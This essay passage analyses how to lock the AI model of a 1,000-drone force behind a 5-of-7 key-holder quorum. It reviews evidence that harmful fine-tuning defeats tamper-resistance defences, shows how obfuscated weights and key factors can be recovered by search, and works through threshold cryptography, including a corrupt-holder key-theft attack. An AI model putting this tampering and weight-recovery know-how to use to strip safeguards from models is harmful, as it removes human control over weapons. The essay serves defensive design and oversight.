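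Larger versions followed, including SEAM, a method described in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025). SEAM works on gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights. It adds a penalty equal to the cosine similarity between the gradients for harmful and ordinary examples, which is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. Reducing this penalty means that each training step toward harmful behaviour also reduces the model's general ability. In the SEAM experiments, weak attacks left the model mostly harmless and strong ones made it collapse.

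So far, results of this kind have mostly not held up. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method called TAR as the first to survive rigorous attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes both TAR and SEAM as brittle. In the broadest retest, *A Few Steps Further* (2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues applied six defences to four models of seven or eight billion weights, about the size of the drones' model, and then trained them on harmful examples for longer than the defences had allowed for. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. On one model, at the highest training rate, the defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and the undefended version at 0.528.

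Two of the six defences were designed to self-destruct. One, SDD (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), teaches a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that retraining it should also damage its general ability. The other, CTRAP, did cause some damage. In one run, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while scores on general questions fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss of about an eighth, which left the attacker with a mostly working model. One exception was a defence called VAA, which kept one model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, though that model was less capable to begin with. Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once, used a single attack dataset and did not test SEAM. But their explanation is convincing: the defender has to commit to a defence before release, and the attacker can then decide how long to train.

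Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has not clearly solved the problem either. O'Brien and colleagues reported that such filtering made models resistant to tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that changing how an unfiltered model represents its weights, which takes little compute, can produce the same apparent resistance, so the filtering may have contributed little. Developers also have few test results to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) runs nine attacks on 21 models in an attempt to standardise the tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

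Self-destruction would suit a quorum gate poorly even if the protection lasted. The methods make a particular harmful skill hard to learn, but an unapproved mission needs the same flying and target recognition as an approved one. The engineers could protect only the model's refusal to act without approval, and the commander would have the weights and could take as long as necessary to train that refusal away.

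### Weights with a missing piece

A stronger design leaves out something the model needs to work. Each layer of a model stores its weights in a grid of numbers, or matrix, W. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits W into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) removes the strongest few, L, and stores the remainder, W − L, on the device. Authorised users get the missing part through a small add-on file and a separate key.

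Removing only the four strongest patterns from each protected layer made Stable Diffusion produce meaningless images and the language model GPT-2 repeat itself endlessly. Putting the patterns back restored the original output, apart from rounding errors, and added less than 1% to the computation. Ahn and colleagues then tried to repair the stripped image model by fine-tuning. On a score for how well pictures match their captions, the original got 0.267 and the stripped version 0.118. Fine-tuning on 100 examples raised this to 0.137, and 100,000 examples raised it to 0.231. That recovered three quarters of the lost score after a single pass through the data, though Ahn and colleagues call the result "far below the original". Removing 64 patterns held the recovered score to 0.187 but made the model 28% slower on a phone. They claim practical resistance, with no cryptographic guarantee, and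 assume that the key stays safe in an enclave.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme*, withhold a set of multipliers instead. Their scheme, KeyObf, shrinks one layer's weights so that a later step has to scale the result back up. If it multiplies the weights by 0.25, for example, the later step has to multiply by 4. KeyObf splits that 4 into a factor of 0.2, which it stores in the model, and a key factor of 20, which it leaves out. Without the key factor, the signal is 20 times too weak.

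In the test most relevant to a quorum gate, Song and colleagues bypassed the authorisation check in versions of the model with and without key factors. The version without them worked normally, while the full version gave invalid output, so the key factors stopped the bypassed model from working. With the right key, six small image classifiers averaged 71.38% accuracy, against 71.39% before. They took nearly twice as long to run, but the key factors added very little of that delay. Most of it came from other disguises, which include giving the model's operations random names such as "wripyx", much as the laboratories had disguised the PAL switch. An analysis tool still extracted 48.9% of the weights, with or without key factors.

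Unlike a cryptographic key, a key factor need only be roughly right. One classifier kept at least 90% of its accuracy when all its factors were anywhere from 4.8% too low to 3.2% too high. About 20 well-spaced guesses would therefore cover the whole permitted range, from 10 to 50. Ten factors needing the same precision would have about ten trillion combinations, but a search program found working values within 2,000 tries, because the model's score after each try showed whether the guess was getting closer. Finer divisions were harder to search:

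| Key factors to find | Successful searches | Average accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 71.1% |
| 10 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% |
| 22 | 1 of 3 | 63.9% |
| 44 | 0 of 3 | 52.6% |
| 88 | 0 of 3 | 7.2% |
| 352 | 0 of 3 | 1.9% |

A search counted as successful if it restored 90% of the original accuracy. With 44 factors, every search failed by this standard, but the recovered model was right more than half the time in a test with 100 possible answers. A commander who cared little about hitting the wrong people might accept that accuracy. The failures at 88 factors and above are encouraging, but a real attacker wouldn't stop after 2,000 tries. All users of a KeyObf model share the same key factors, so a leak from one drone would unlock the other 999. Song and colleagues leave revoking keys to future work.

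Other methods of scrambling weights have a poor record. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that several published schemes combine the same few operations, such as shuffling or rescaling the columns of a matrix or adding a simple mask. These leave much of the original structure visible, especially if the attacker has the public model the developer started from. Changing the scrambling key regularly weakens the protection further because it gives the attacker more versions to compare. One scheme they broke, ArrowCloak, was designed in response to earlier attacks, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports another way to recover its weights. LoREnc and KeyObf also rely on removing a simple component or rescaling, which is a reason to be wary of them. *Amulet* (2025) claims a mathematical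 proof that its scrambled weights leak nothing about the originals, but Zhou and colleagues claim no such general security for their own improved scheme.

### Fully encrypted weights

Standard encryption avoids these partial failures. A 256-bit key with one wrong bit produces noise as useless as the noise from a key that is wrong throughout, so an attacker searching for the key can't tell when a guess is close. If the engineers use the cipher properly, comparing the encrypted files on all 1,000 drones doesn't help the attacker either. The builders can publish the whole design because only the key has to stay secret.

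Engineers can also tie the encrypted file to one machine. *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes how to derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences in a chip, so that the file is useless on any other device. This alone would not restrain a commander who has the right chip, but it could be a useful second layer beneath the quorum's key, preferably with a standard cipher instead of the paper's less familiar one.

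Ahn and colleagues object that a fully encrypted model still has to be readable in memory while it runs. That is true, and it is the main weakness of the drone force's design. LoREnc reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the device needs both parts of the model to do useful work, and anyone who captures both has the whole model. Computing directly on encrypted numbers would avoid the exposure, but Cheng and colleagues say the strongest form runs 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, which is far too slow for a drone.

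### Where the warhead comparison fails

A thief who triggers the protection in a permissive action link (PAL) is left with a broken warhead. Software alone can't protect encrypted model weights this way, because the commander's staff can copy the 14-gigabyte file first and attack the copies as often as they like. The protection has to come from hardware, such as a chip that erases its key when somebody opens its casing.

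Bypassing the lock on one warhead yields only one usable warhead, but a readable copy of the weights works in all 1,000 drones and in any that the commander builds later, and nobody can recall it. Adding drones also makes a leak more likely, unlike adding independent strong links, which makes failure less likely. If the protection on each drone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting the weights leak during a mission, the chance of at least one leak with 40 drones flying is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4%. After 50 such missions it is about 86%.

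Drones can recover from a false alarm more easily than nuclear warheads can. A false alarm disables a warhead until the factory has rebuilt it, so designers have to be careful about what sets off the protection. If a drone wrongly erases its key, the encrypted file is still intact and five key holders can release the key again. The drones' protection can therefore be much more sensitive, provided the force can manage without the affected drones until the holders respond.

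An integral lock also works best in a part that the thief can't replace. Weapons-grade plutonium is very hard to obtain, but AI models are much easier to replace because the best freely downloadable ones are only several months behind the best closed ones, according to *TamperBench*.

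## Choosing how many key holders must agree

Even with a well-built lock, the designers of the drone force must decide how many of the seven key holders have to agree to open it. A small quorum makes it easier for the wrong people to unlock the drones, while a large one means a few absent holders can ground a lawful mission.

### The always/never dilemma

Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand to the always/never dilemma that US leaders faced early in the Cold War: civilians should control nuclear weapons far more tightly than ordinary ones. This can worsen the conflict between always and never. For instance, if only the president may order a launch, the force is left without orders when the president dies in the first minutes of a war.

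According to Wiese, missile crews call the "always" requirement "positive control" and the "never" requirement "nuclear surety". For the drone force, "always" means that a lawful mission can go ahead when the commander needs it, and "never" means that no mission goes ahead without genuine approval. Civilian control depends on who holds the keys. Seven generals might be as honest and as easy to reach as a ministry, a parliamentary committee and a high court, but if the generals held all the keys, no civilian would have a say.

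### Lockout and wrongful release in numbers

Suppose each holder is reachable in time for 95% of requests and has a 10% chance of being corruptible, meaning that someone planning an unlawful mission could bribe, threaten or trick that holder into approving it. Assume for now that the holders are independent, so one holder's absence or corruption doesn't make the others' more likely.

A lockout occurs when fewer than k of the n holders are reachable. A wrongful release is possible when at least k are corruptible. If a is the chance of reaching a holder and c is the chance that a holder is corruptible, the binomial formula gives:

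P(lockout) = sum, for i from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, i) × a^i × (1 − a)^(n − i)

P(wrongful release) = sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × c^i × (1 − c)^(n − i)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i holders out of n. For a quorum of five, the chance of wrongful release is 21 × 0.1^5 × 0.9^2 + 7 × 0.1^6 × 0.9 + 0.1^7, or about 0.018%.

| Quorum | Lockout, per request | Wrongful release |
|---|---|---|
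| 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.018% |
| 6-of-7 | 4.4% | 0.0006% |
| 7-of-7 | 30% | 0.00001% |

Every request carries a new risk of lockout, whereas a holder's corruptibility might last for a whole term of office. Suppose the force requests 1,000 missions during that term. Requiring five holders to agree instead of four then causes about 3.6 extra lockouts and cuts the chance of a wrongful release by about a quarter of a percentage point. That is worthwhile if one wrongful release, which might be a coup, is worse than about 1,400 lockouts. Requiring six instead of five causes about 41 more lockouts and reduces the chance of a wrongful release by much less, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful release is worse than about 240,000 lockouts. Some people might accept even that, since many lockouts would only delay a mission by a few hours, but five looks sensible on these assumptions.

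These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If each holder has a 20% chance of being corruptible, the risk of wrongful release at 5-of-7 rises from 0.018% to 0.47%, about 26 times as high. If each holder is reachable only 90% of the time, the risk of lockout rises from 0.38% to 2.6%. Nobody can measure the corruptibility of a high court to within a factor of two, so the table is useful for comparing quorums but not for certifying that one is safe.

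Adding holders can reduce both risks at once. With the original figures, a 7-of-11 quorum would have a lockout risk of 0.011% and a wrongful-release risk of 0.0023%, both well below those of 5-of-7. However, it is difficult to find four more institutions as reliable and independent as the first seven.

### The cryptographers who lost a key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the world's experts on such schemes, locked itself out of its own election for three directors and four officers. It used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots, and split the key among three trustees. It required all three parts to count the votes so that no two trustees could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers considered collusion a much greater risk than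 locking themselves out.

Voting in the IACR's election closed on 16 November, but the votes could not be counted because one of the three trustees, Moti Yung, had permanently lost his private key. The association ran the election again from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025), this time requiring only two of the three trustees to decrypt the votes (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). It also promised a set procedure for looking after keys, and Yung announced that he would step down as a trustee.

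Readers of Schneier's blog objected that two trustees could now do exactly what the old rule had prevented. One suggested 3-of-5 instead. The drone force's figures of 95% and 10% show what that would achieve:

| Quorum | Lockout | Wrongful release |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |

Two more trustees would have made the new scheme better on both counts, and no pair could have colluded successfully.

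A lost share is also worse than an absent holder, because an absent holder may return. If two of the drone force's seven holders lose their shares, the 5-of-7 quorum becomes 5-of-5 and the chance of a lockout rises from 0.38% to 23%. The force therefore needs a way to replace lost shares while at least five usable ones remain.

### Blocking minorities

The smallest group that can block a mission has n − k + 1 members. At 5-of-7, three holders can block, since only four remain if three refuse. Blocking takes four holders at 4-of-7, two at 6-of-7 and one at 7-of-7.

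This veto is much of the reason for having a quorum. Three alarmed holders can ground the drones even if the other four belong to the ruler's party. But corrupt holders can use the veto too. If each holder has a 10% chance of being corruptible, the chance that enough are corruptible to block a lawful mission is 0.27% at 4-of-7, 2.6% at 5-of-7, 15% at 6-of-7 and 52% at 7-of-7. Under the strictest rule, an enemy planning an invasion would need to corrupt only one holder to ground the defenders' drones. Holders might also withhold approval until they receive favours, which becomes easier when chips need regular new signatures.

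Quorum size also matters if the country splits. Suppose the holders divide four to three over which of two governments is lawful. A 4-of-7 rule lets only the larger side fly the drones, and a 5-of-7 rule grounds them for both. A 3-of-7 rule would let both sides fly them, which is a good reason not to go below four.

### When one cause affects several holders

Real key holders aren't independent. They live under the same government and may buy their equipment from the same supplier, so whoever captures one may be able to capture the rest.

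If there is a 1% chance that a ruler becomes powerful enough to coerce all seven holders, the chance of a wrongful release is 0.01 + 0.99 × P, where P is the chance when the holders decide independently. If instead four holders already do whatever the ruler asks and the other three are independent, the ruler needs only enough of those three to complete the quorum.

| Quorum | All holders independent | 1% chance of capturing all seven | Four holders already obey the ruler |
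|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 0.27% | 1.27% | 100% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.018% | 1.02% | 27% |
| 6-of-7 | 0.0006% | 1.00% | 2.8% |
| 7-of-7 | 0.00001% | 1.00% | 0.1% |

A larger quorum barely helps against a ruler who might capture every key holder. Raising the quorum from five holders to seven reduces the risk from 1.02% to 1.00% but increases lockouts from 0.38% to 30%. A larger quorum does help when the ruler controls only some of the holders. A ruler who can coerce exactly five would fail against a quorum of six, though someone with that much power can probably frighten or replace one more.

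Choosing the holders carefully is a better defence. If no branch of government or other body controls more than two of the seven shares, any five holders must come from at least three bodies, and no single body can block a mission. The scheme then needs at least four bodies that don't answer to one another, which may be more than some countries have. A human rights commission or the parliamentary opposition might qualify. A foreign ally would be harder for the ruler to threaten, but it would have its own views on which missions to approve.

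Hackers can also compromise several key holders at once. If all seven holders keep their shares on the same model of device, an attacker who finds one flaw in it may be able to use it against all seven. Buying from seven suppliers reduces this risk, but AI has made it much easier to find a separate way into each system.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models attacking the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. At that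 price, attacking seven different networks of similar difficulty would cost about $350.

The models had their cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A well-defended ministry should be harder to break into. Even so, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. Designers can no longer assume that breaking into seven networks takes seven times as many scarce experts as breaking into one.

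The test involved a company network, so it doesn't show that a model could reach a device with no network connection. The Minuteman missile complex mostly works without outside connections, and Wiese quotes an officer who says its age also protects it ("protection through antiquity"). The drone force's holders could likewise keep their shares on offline devices, with an aide carrying each order in and each partial result out. That would be slower, and some holders who could answer by phone in ten minutes would no longer count as reachable.

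### Launch votes in a Minuteman squadron

Launching a Minuteman III missile requires a small quorum of two crews' votes. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes a launch centre where the two officers' switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both keys. The second vote had to come from another launch centre or an airborne command post. A crew can send its vote to any number of missiles in its squadron, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* (2016).

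The safety rules now in force suggest that a single vote can also take effect if no other launch centre cancels it. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) normally require at least two launch centres in a squadron to monitor each missile and be able to inhibit it, or cancel a launch command. They also set a "one-vote timer" of at least 30 minutes, to give the other centres time to notice and cancel a lone command. The timer would be pointless if a lone vote could never take effect, so the official claim that one crew can't launch by itself seems to depend on another crew being able to stop it. Presumably the Air Force wants a single surviving centre to be able to carry out the president's order after an attack has destroyed the others. The Air Force's earlier *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996)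 set a minimum of 30 minutes for some missile systems and six hours for another.

If only one centre can still monitor and inhibit the missiles, its crew must normally erase the launch codes and keep only the code for cancelling a launch. Otherwise the missiles have to be locked by hand. At higher states of readiness, the crew may keep the launch codes, but a second crew must join them as soon as possible, and both crews must verify an order before acting on it. Because the two crews then share a room, one intruder or one forged message could affect both.

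The Air Force thus favours "never" in peacetime and shifts toward "always" as war approaches. The drone force could do the same, but its commander must not decide whether war is approaching. Otherwise the commander could declare an emergency to get a smaller quorum.

### Approving each mission, each period or each conflict

Designers can also change how often the holders have to agree. If the holders must approve every mission, they see the place, the hours and the drones each time, which best protects people living where the drones will fly. But more approvals also mean more chances for a lockout. Over 100 missions, a 5-of-7 quorum has a 31% chance of at least one lockout.

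Quorums fail to assemble more often when a mission is urgent. A holder who is reachable within a day 95% of the time may be reachable within ten minutes only 70% of the time. A quorum of five would then fail to assemble for 35% of urgent requests, and a quorum of four for 13%.

Weekly approval is easier for busy judges and legislators, and it lets the commander respond quickly. But if the commander turns against the government on Monday, the drones may keep working until Sunday. A missed renewal also grounds the whole force instead of only the 40 drones on one mission.

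Approval for a whole conflict suits the commander best because the key holders need to assemble only once. But it is almost as hard to reverse as a parliament's vote to go to war. The holders might approve the use of drones to defend a border and find the same drones deployed over their own capital two years later.

### Higher quorums for graver uses

Forethought proposes that larger changes of objective should need more approvers, which would let the force require fewer approvals for a reconnaissance flight than for an attack. The rules might require three of the seven holders to approve an unarmed flight abroad, five to approve an armed mission abroad and six to approve any armed use at home. The quorum of three would almost never lock out a flight, but it would have a 2.6% chance of wrongful release. The quorum of six would lock out one request in 23, which a government could probably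 tolerate at home because it also has police officers.

Varying the quorum by mission gives the commander quick approval of routine flights and gives citizens extra protection from their own government. But cryptography can only attach a quorum to a key, whatever the commander intends to do with it. If the same weights serve both reconnaissance and attack, three holders who approve a reconnaissance mission have also released the model needed for an attack. The designers therefore need separate models under separate keys, or chips that enforce the limits. Separate models may not be enough by themselves, since a reconnaissance model that can find people is also useful for aiming at them.

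The holders should also decide which category a mission belongs to, because a commander who can label an attack on protesters as reconnaissance needs to persuade only three of them.

### Advance delegation

The holders could also approve some uses beforehand, as Eisenhower did with nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven US commanders had such authority between his presidency and Gerald Ford's. Their authority went beyond defending American airspace. One plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, in certain circumstances, if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing it to allow a response against only one of them.

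Delegation costs almost nothing, while a communications network that could survive every attack would be ruinously expensive. Delegation also gives an enemy less reason to kill the leaders, because their deaths would no longer disarm the force. Feaver and Geers consider delegation legally sounder than letting command pass automatically to the next officer in line, since the president sets the conditions and can take back control when communications return. They admit that doing so could be difficult during a crisis.

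Their main objection applies directly to a quorum gate. A commander with delegated authority must have everything needed to give a valid order, so a coded lock can't block it. The commander can therefore also make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone lower in the chain of command. If five holders give the drone commander the means to recover the data key in an emergency, the commander can also recover it when there is no emergency. The holders can write conditions into the agreement, but enforcing them depends on the commander's honesty or tamper-resistant hardware.

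The case for delegation is stronger for defensive weapons, which have little time to act and may do less harm if someone misuses them. The key holders might release a separate model in advance that only intercepts incoming missiles, and keep the attack model locked. Troops near the front would gain most from this. In an essay on nuclear command, Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability when they let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. That is a reason to keep any exception for defensive weapons narrow.

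The holders can also delegate to deputies rather than to the commander. Suppose each holder has a deputy who can use the same share and is equally likely to be reachable and to be corruptible. At least one of the pair is then reachable 99.75% of the time, but the chance that at least one is corruptible rises to 19%. With a quorum of six, the lockout risk is 0.013% and the wrongful-release risk is 0.028%. Compared with a quorum of five and no deputies, lockouts are about 29 times rarer, but wrongful release is somewhat more likely.

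### When the holders don't answer

Until someone releases the data key, encrypted weights stay locked if the holders do not respond. Once a drone has the key or a working licence, the designers have to decide whether it should stop if it receives no further messages.

If the weapons lock when key holders don't respond, a commander gains nothing by cutting the holders' phone lines. An enemy might gain a lot, because killing or jamming any three of the seven would ground the force. If the weapons keep running instead, troops at the front don't have to worry about losing their drones this way, but someone planning a coup can arrest the holders and keep the drones flying. The Minuteman rules include both defaults. A lone launch vote seems to take effect if the other launch centres do nothing until the timer runs out, while in peacetime a centre left on its own loses its launch codes.

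A drone that runs until it receives an order to stop also has a check that its owner can remove, because the commander's technician only has to disconnect the receiver. The key holders' approval remains necessary only if the drone needs something new from them to continue.

Designers can compromise with a permission that expires after a fixed time. A seven-day permission would keep the force working through a weekend of jamming, but it would also give a rebellious commander up to a week, and a coup may succeed or fail within a day or two. A 24-hour permission would be safer against a coup but easier for an enemy to disrupt. A drone whose permission expires in flight should probably finish that flight and not take off again, because an armed aircraft that shuts down in the air endangers anyone below.

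## Generating the key so that nobody holds all of it

A 5-of-7 quorum is worthless if somebody has a copy of the whole private key. The drone force's seven holders therefore need shares of a key that no person or machine has ever held whole. Cryptographers worked out how to do this between 1979 and 1999. Their methods protect the quorum's private key well, but the data key still has to pass through a machine that could keep a copy.

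### Shamir's secret sharing

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret number among n people so that any k of them can recover it and any k − 1 learn nothing about it. His method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k determine a curve whose formula has powers of x up to k − 1.

In a 3-of-5 scheme with the secret 11, for example, a dealer picks two random numbers, 8 and 7, and uses them to form f(x) = 11 + 8x + 7x² modulo 31, where "modulo 31" means keeping only the remainder after division by 31. Each holder's share is the value of f at that holder's number.

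| Holder | Calculation | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 + 8 + 7 = 26 | 26 |
| 2 | 11 + 16 + 28 = 55 | 24 |
| 3 | 11 + 24 + 63 = 98 | 5 |
| 4 | 11 + 32 + 112 = 155 | 0 |
| 5 | 11 + 40 + 175 = 226 | 9 |

The secret is f(0), which the dealer gives to nobody. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover it by computing 3·26 − 3·24 + 5 = 11. The multipliers, here 3, −3 and 1, come from a standard formula called Lagrange interpolation and depend only on which holders take part. For holders 2, 4 and 5, the multipliers are 24, 26 and 13, and the sum is 24·24 + 26·0 + 13·9 = 693, which also leaves 11 after division by 31.

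If holders 1 and 2 compare shares without holder 3, they learn only that the secret equals 6 plus holder 3's share. If that share is 5, the secret is 11. If it is 6, the secret is 12, and so on through all 31 possibilities. Because the dealer chose the 8 and the 7 at random, each possibility is as likely as it was before the two holders compared shares, and no amount of computing power changes that.

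For a 5-of-7 scheme, the dealer picks four random numbers instead of two and uses powers up to x⁴. A prime number of about 78 digits replaces 31.

The machine that adds up the shares ends up with the whole key and can then decrypt anything anyone ever encrypts to the quorum. The drones' threshold decryption avoids this because the holders never reconstruct the key, as NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* explains.

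### What a dishonest dealer can do

Shamir's method needs a trusted dealer. The dealer picks the polynomial, so he or she knows the secret and can write it down. The holders have no way to check whether this has happened, because the five shares look the same either way.

The dealer can also hand out bad shares. If holder 3 receives a 6 instead of a 5, the first three holders get 3·26 − 3·24 + 6 = 12, which is the wrong secret. Holder 3 can't tell, because a 6 looks as random as a 5. In the drone force, a dealer who gave bad shares to three of the seven holders would leave only four good ones, and no quorum could unlock the drones. A subtler dealer might give bad shares only to the two holders from the opposition, so that only the other five together could unlock the drones. In either case the holders might not find out until the first mission.

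In 1987 the cryptographer Paul Feldman published a way for holders to check their shares without revealing them. It uses a number g whose powers are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the small example, g can be 7, with every result taken modulo 311. The powers of 7 then repeat every 31 steps, which fits the polynomial's arithmetic.

1. The dealer publishes a commitment to each number in the polynomial, which is g raised to that number. These are 7¹¹ = 250, 7⁸ = 105 and 7⁷ = 15.
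2. The dealer privately sends each holder a share, as before.
3. Holder j checks that g^share = C₀ × C₁^j × C₂^(j²), where C₀, C₁ and C₂ are the three commitments.

For holder 3, the left side is 7⁵ = 13, and the right side is 250 × 105³ × 15⁹, which is also 13. They match because multiplying powers of 7 adds their exponents, so the right side is 7 raised to 11 + 8·3 + 7·9, or f(3). If the dealer had sent 6 instead of 5, the left side would be 7⁶ = 91, and holder 3 could complain before anyone relied on the key. All the holders must see the same commitments, because otherwise a dealer could send each holder a bad share and a different set of commitments that fits it.

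With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying all 31 powers of 7. With a real key there are about 10^77 powers, and nobody knows a feasible way to find the secret from its power on an ordinary computer. This is a weaker guarantee than Shamir's, which holds against unlimited computing power. But the first commitment, g raised to the secret, is also the public key in ElGamal, a standard encryption method, so the holders would have to publish it anyway.

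Feldman's check catches bad shares, but the dealer still knows that the secret is 11.

### Letting every holder deal

In 1991 Torben Pedersen removed the single dealer by making every holder a dealer. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, in *REACTIVE*, a study of how election officials handle decryption keys, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Each holder picks a random polynomial and publishes commitments to its numbers.
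2. Each holder privately sends every other holder a share of that polynomial.
3. Each holder checks the shares received, using Feldman's equation.
4. Each holder adds up the shares received, including the one from their own polynomial. The total is that holder's share of the quorum's key. Multiplying everyone's first commitments together gives the public key.

The table shows a 3-of-5 example in which holder 1 uses the polynomial from before and the others pick their own.

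| Dealer | Secret contribution | Share for 1 | Share for 2 | Share for 3 | Share for 4 | Share for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 11 | 26 | 24 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Holder 2 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Holder 3 | 19 | 26 | 4 | 15 | 28 | 12 |
| Holder 4 | 27 | 0 | 10 | 26 | 17 | 14 |
| Holder 5 | 10 | 23 | 9 | 30 | 24 | 22 |
| Total, modulo 31 | 9 | 24 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 10 |

The private key is 9, but nobody has calculated it. Holder 1 knows the 11 and the shares in one column, which is not enough to calculate the key. Any three holders could recover the key from the bottom row. For the first three, 3·24 − 3·13 + 7 = 40, which leaves 9. Everyone can compute the public key, 7⁹ = 113, from the commitments.

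### Why five of seven needs an extra proof

Pedersen's basic scheme assumes that most of the holders are honest. For a quorum of k, it needs at least 2k − 1 holders. Seven holders are enough for a quorum of four, but a quorum of five needs nine, so the basic scheme does not protect the drone force's 5-of-7 rule.

Benaloh and colleagues show how one corrupt holder can end up with the whole private key. The corrupt holder waits until everyone else has published their commitments, then picks a private key and computes the matching public key. Dividing this public key by the other holders' first commitments gives the commitment that the corrupt holder must publish to make it the group's public key. The corrupt holder doesn't know the number behind this commitment, so can't deal shares honestly, but can invent shares and adjust the remaining commitments until the honest holders' checks succeed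 and the ceremony looks normal to them.

This attack works whenever the honest holders are too few to reconstruct a dealer's secret from their own shares. In a 5-of-7 scheme, three corrupt holders leave only four honest ones, so those three can steal a key that is supposed to need five. Brandão (2026), in *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call*, distinguishes the number of parties who must take part from the number who can be malicious without breaking the system. For the basic scheme at 5-of-7, five must take part and at most two can be malicious. A buyer who asks a supplier only how many must take part could easily assume that the system tolerates four malicious parties.

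The repairs take little extra work. The holders can first lock in their commitments, for example by publishing hashes of them, and reveal them only when all the hashes are in. Or each holder can add a Schnorr proof, which shows that the holder knows the number behind a commitment without revealing it. ElectionGuard, a free software kit for elections, uses such proofs.

A 2013 paper on election keys offered a proof that Pedersen's scheme was safe for any quorum size, but Benaloh and colleagues found that the proof had overlooked this attack. The security argument for Belenios, an online voting system, cited that paper, but Belenios was not vulnerable because it also made each trustee prove knowledge of their final share. Benaloh and colleagues prove that this version is as secure as ordinary ElGamal encryption with up to k − 1 corrupt holders, or four in the drone force. Their proof assumes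 that the attacker chooses whom to corrupt beforehand, but a ruler might watch the holders for a year before choosing whom to threaten.

### When a biased key matters

In 1999 Rosario Gennaro and three co-authors found a subtler flaw in Pedersen's scheme that exists even if most holders are honest. Suppose two corrupt holders want the public key to end in a 0 when written in binary. The first deals some bad shares. After seeing everyone's commitments, they work out what the public key will be with and without the first holder's contribution. If they prefer the key without it, the second holder joins the complaints about the bad shares and gets the first disqualified. This gives them two chances at a 0 instead of one, so they succeed three quarters of the time instead of half.

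Gennaro and co-authors solve this by settling whose contributions count before anyone can see their effect. Each holder first publishes commitments that include a second random number, which hides the contribution completely. The holders check their shares and agree on whose contributions are valid, and only then reveal the ordinary commitments that determine the public key. If a holder refuses at that point, the others pool their shares of that holder's contribution and include it anyway. In a 5-of-7 scheme this needs five cooperative holders, so three corrupt ones could still force a restart, which would generate a new random key.

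For the drones' encryption key, the bias hardly matters. Three corrupt holders who can each stay in or drop out can choose among eight possible keys. If an attacker can break one key in 2^128, that choice raises the chance of getting a breakable key to at most eight in 2^128, which is still negligible. Gennaro and co-authors later showed that Pedersen's simpler scheme is good enough for one common type of signature. The bias would matter if the force also used the public key as a source of random numbers, for example to choose which drones an inspector opens. The drone force should fix the stolen-key attack first, because it is far more serious.

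### Whose computers hold the shares

All these guarantees assume that each holder controls the device that does the calculations, but Benaloh and colleagues found that election trustees rarely control theirs. When Franklin County, Idaho, used ElectionGuard in 2022, the trustees were ordinary citizens who used devices with preinstalled software. The election administrator then kept the devices in safes that the administrator controlled, along with thumb drives holding backup copies of the keys. The devices required a trustee's fingerprint, but the administrator might have been able to get the keys from the thumb drives instead. The county recorded only 113 ballots this way, so little was at stake.

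Organisers are understandably tempted to keep copies of the keys, because people will blame them if a trustee loses one. The drone force's organisers would be even more tempted, especially if they had read about the cryptographers who were unable to count the votes in their own election.

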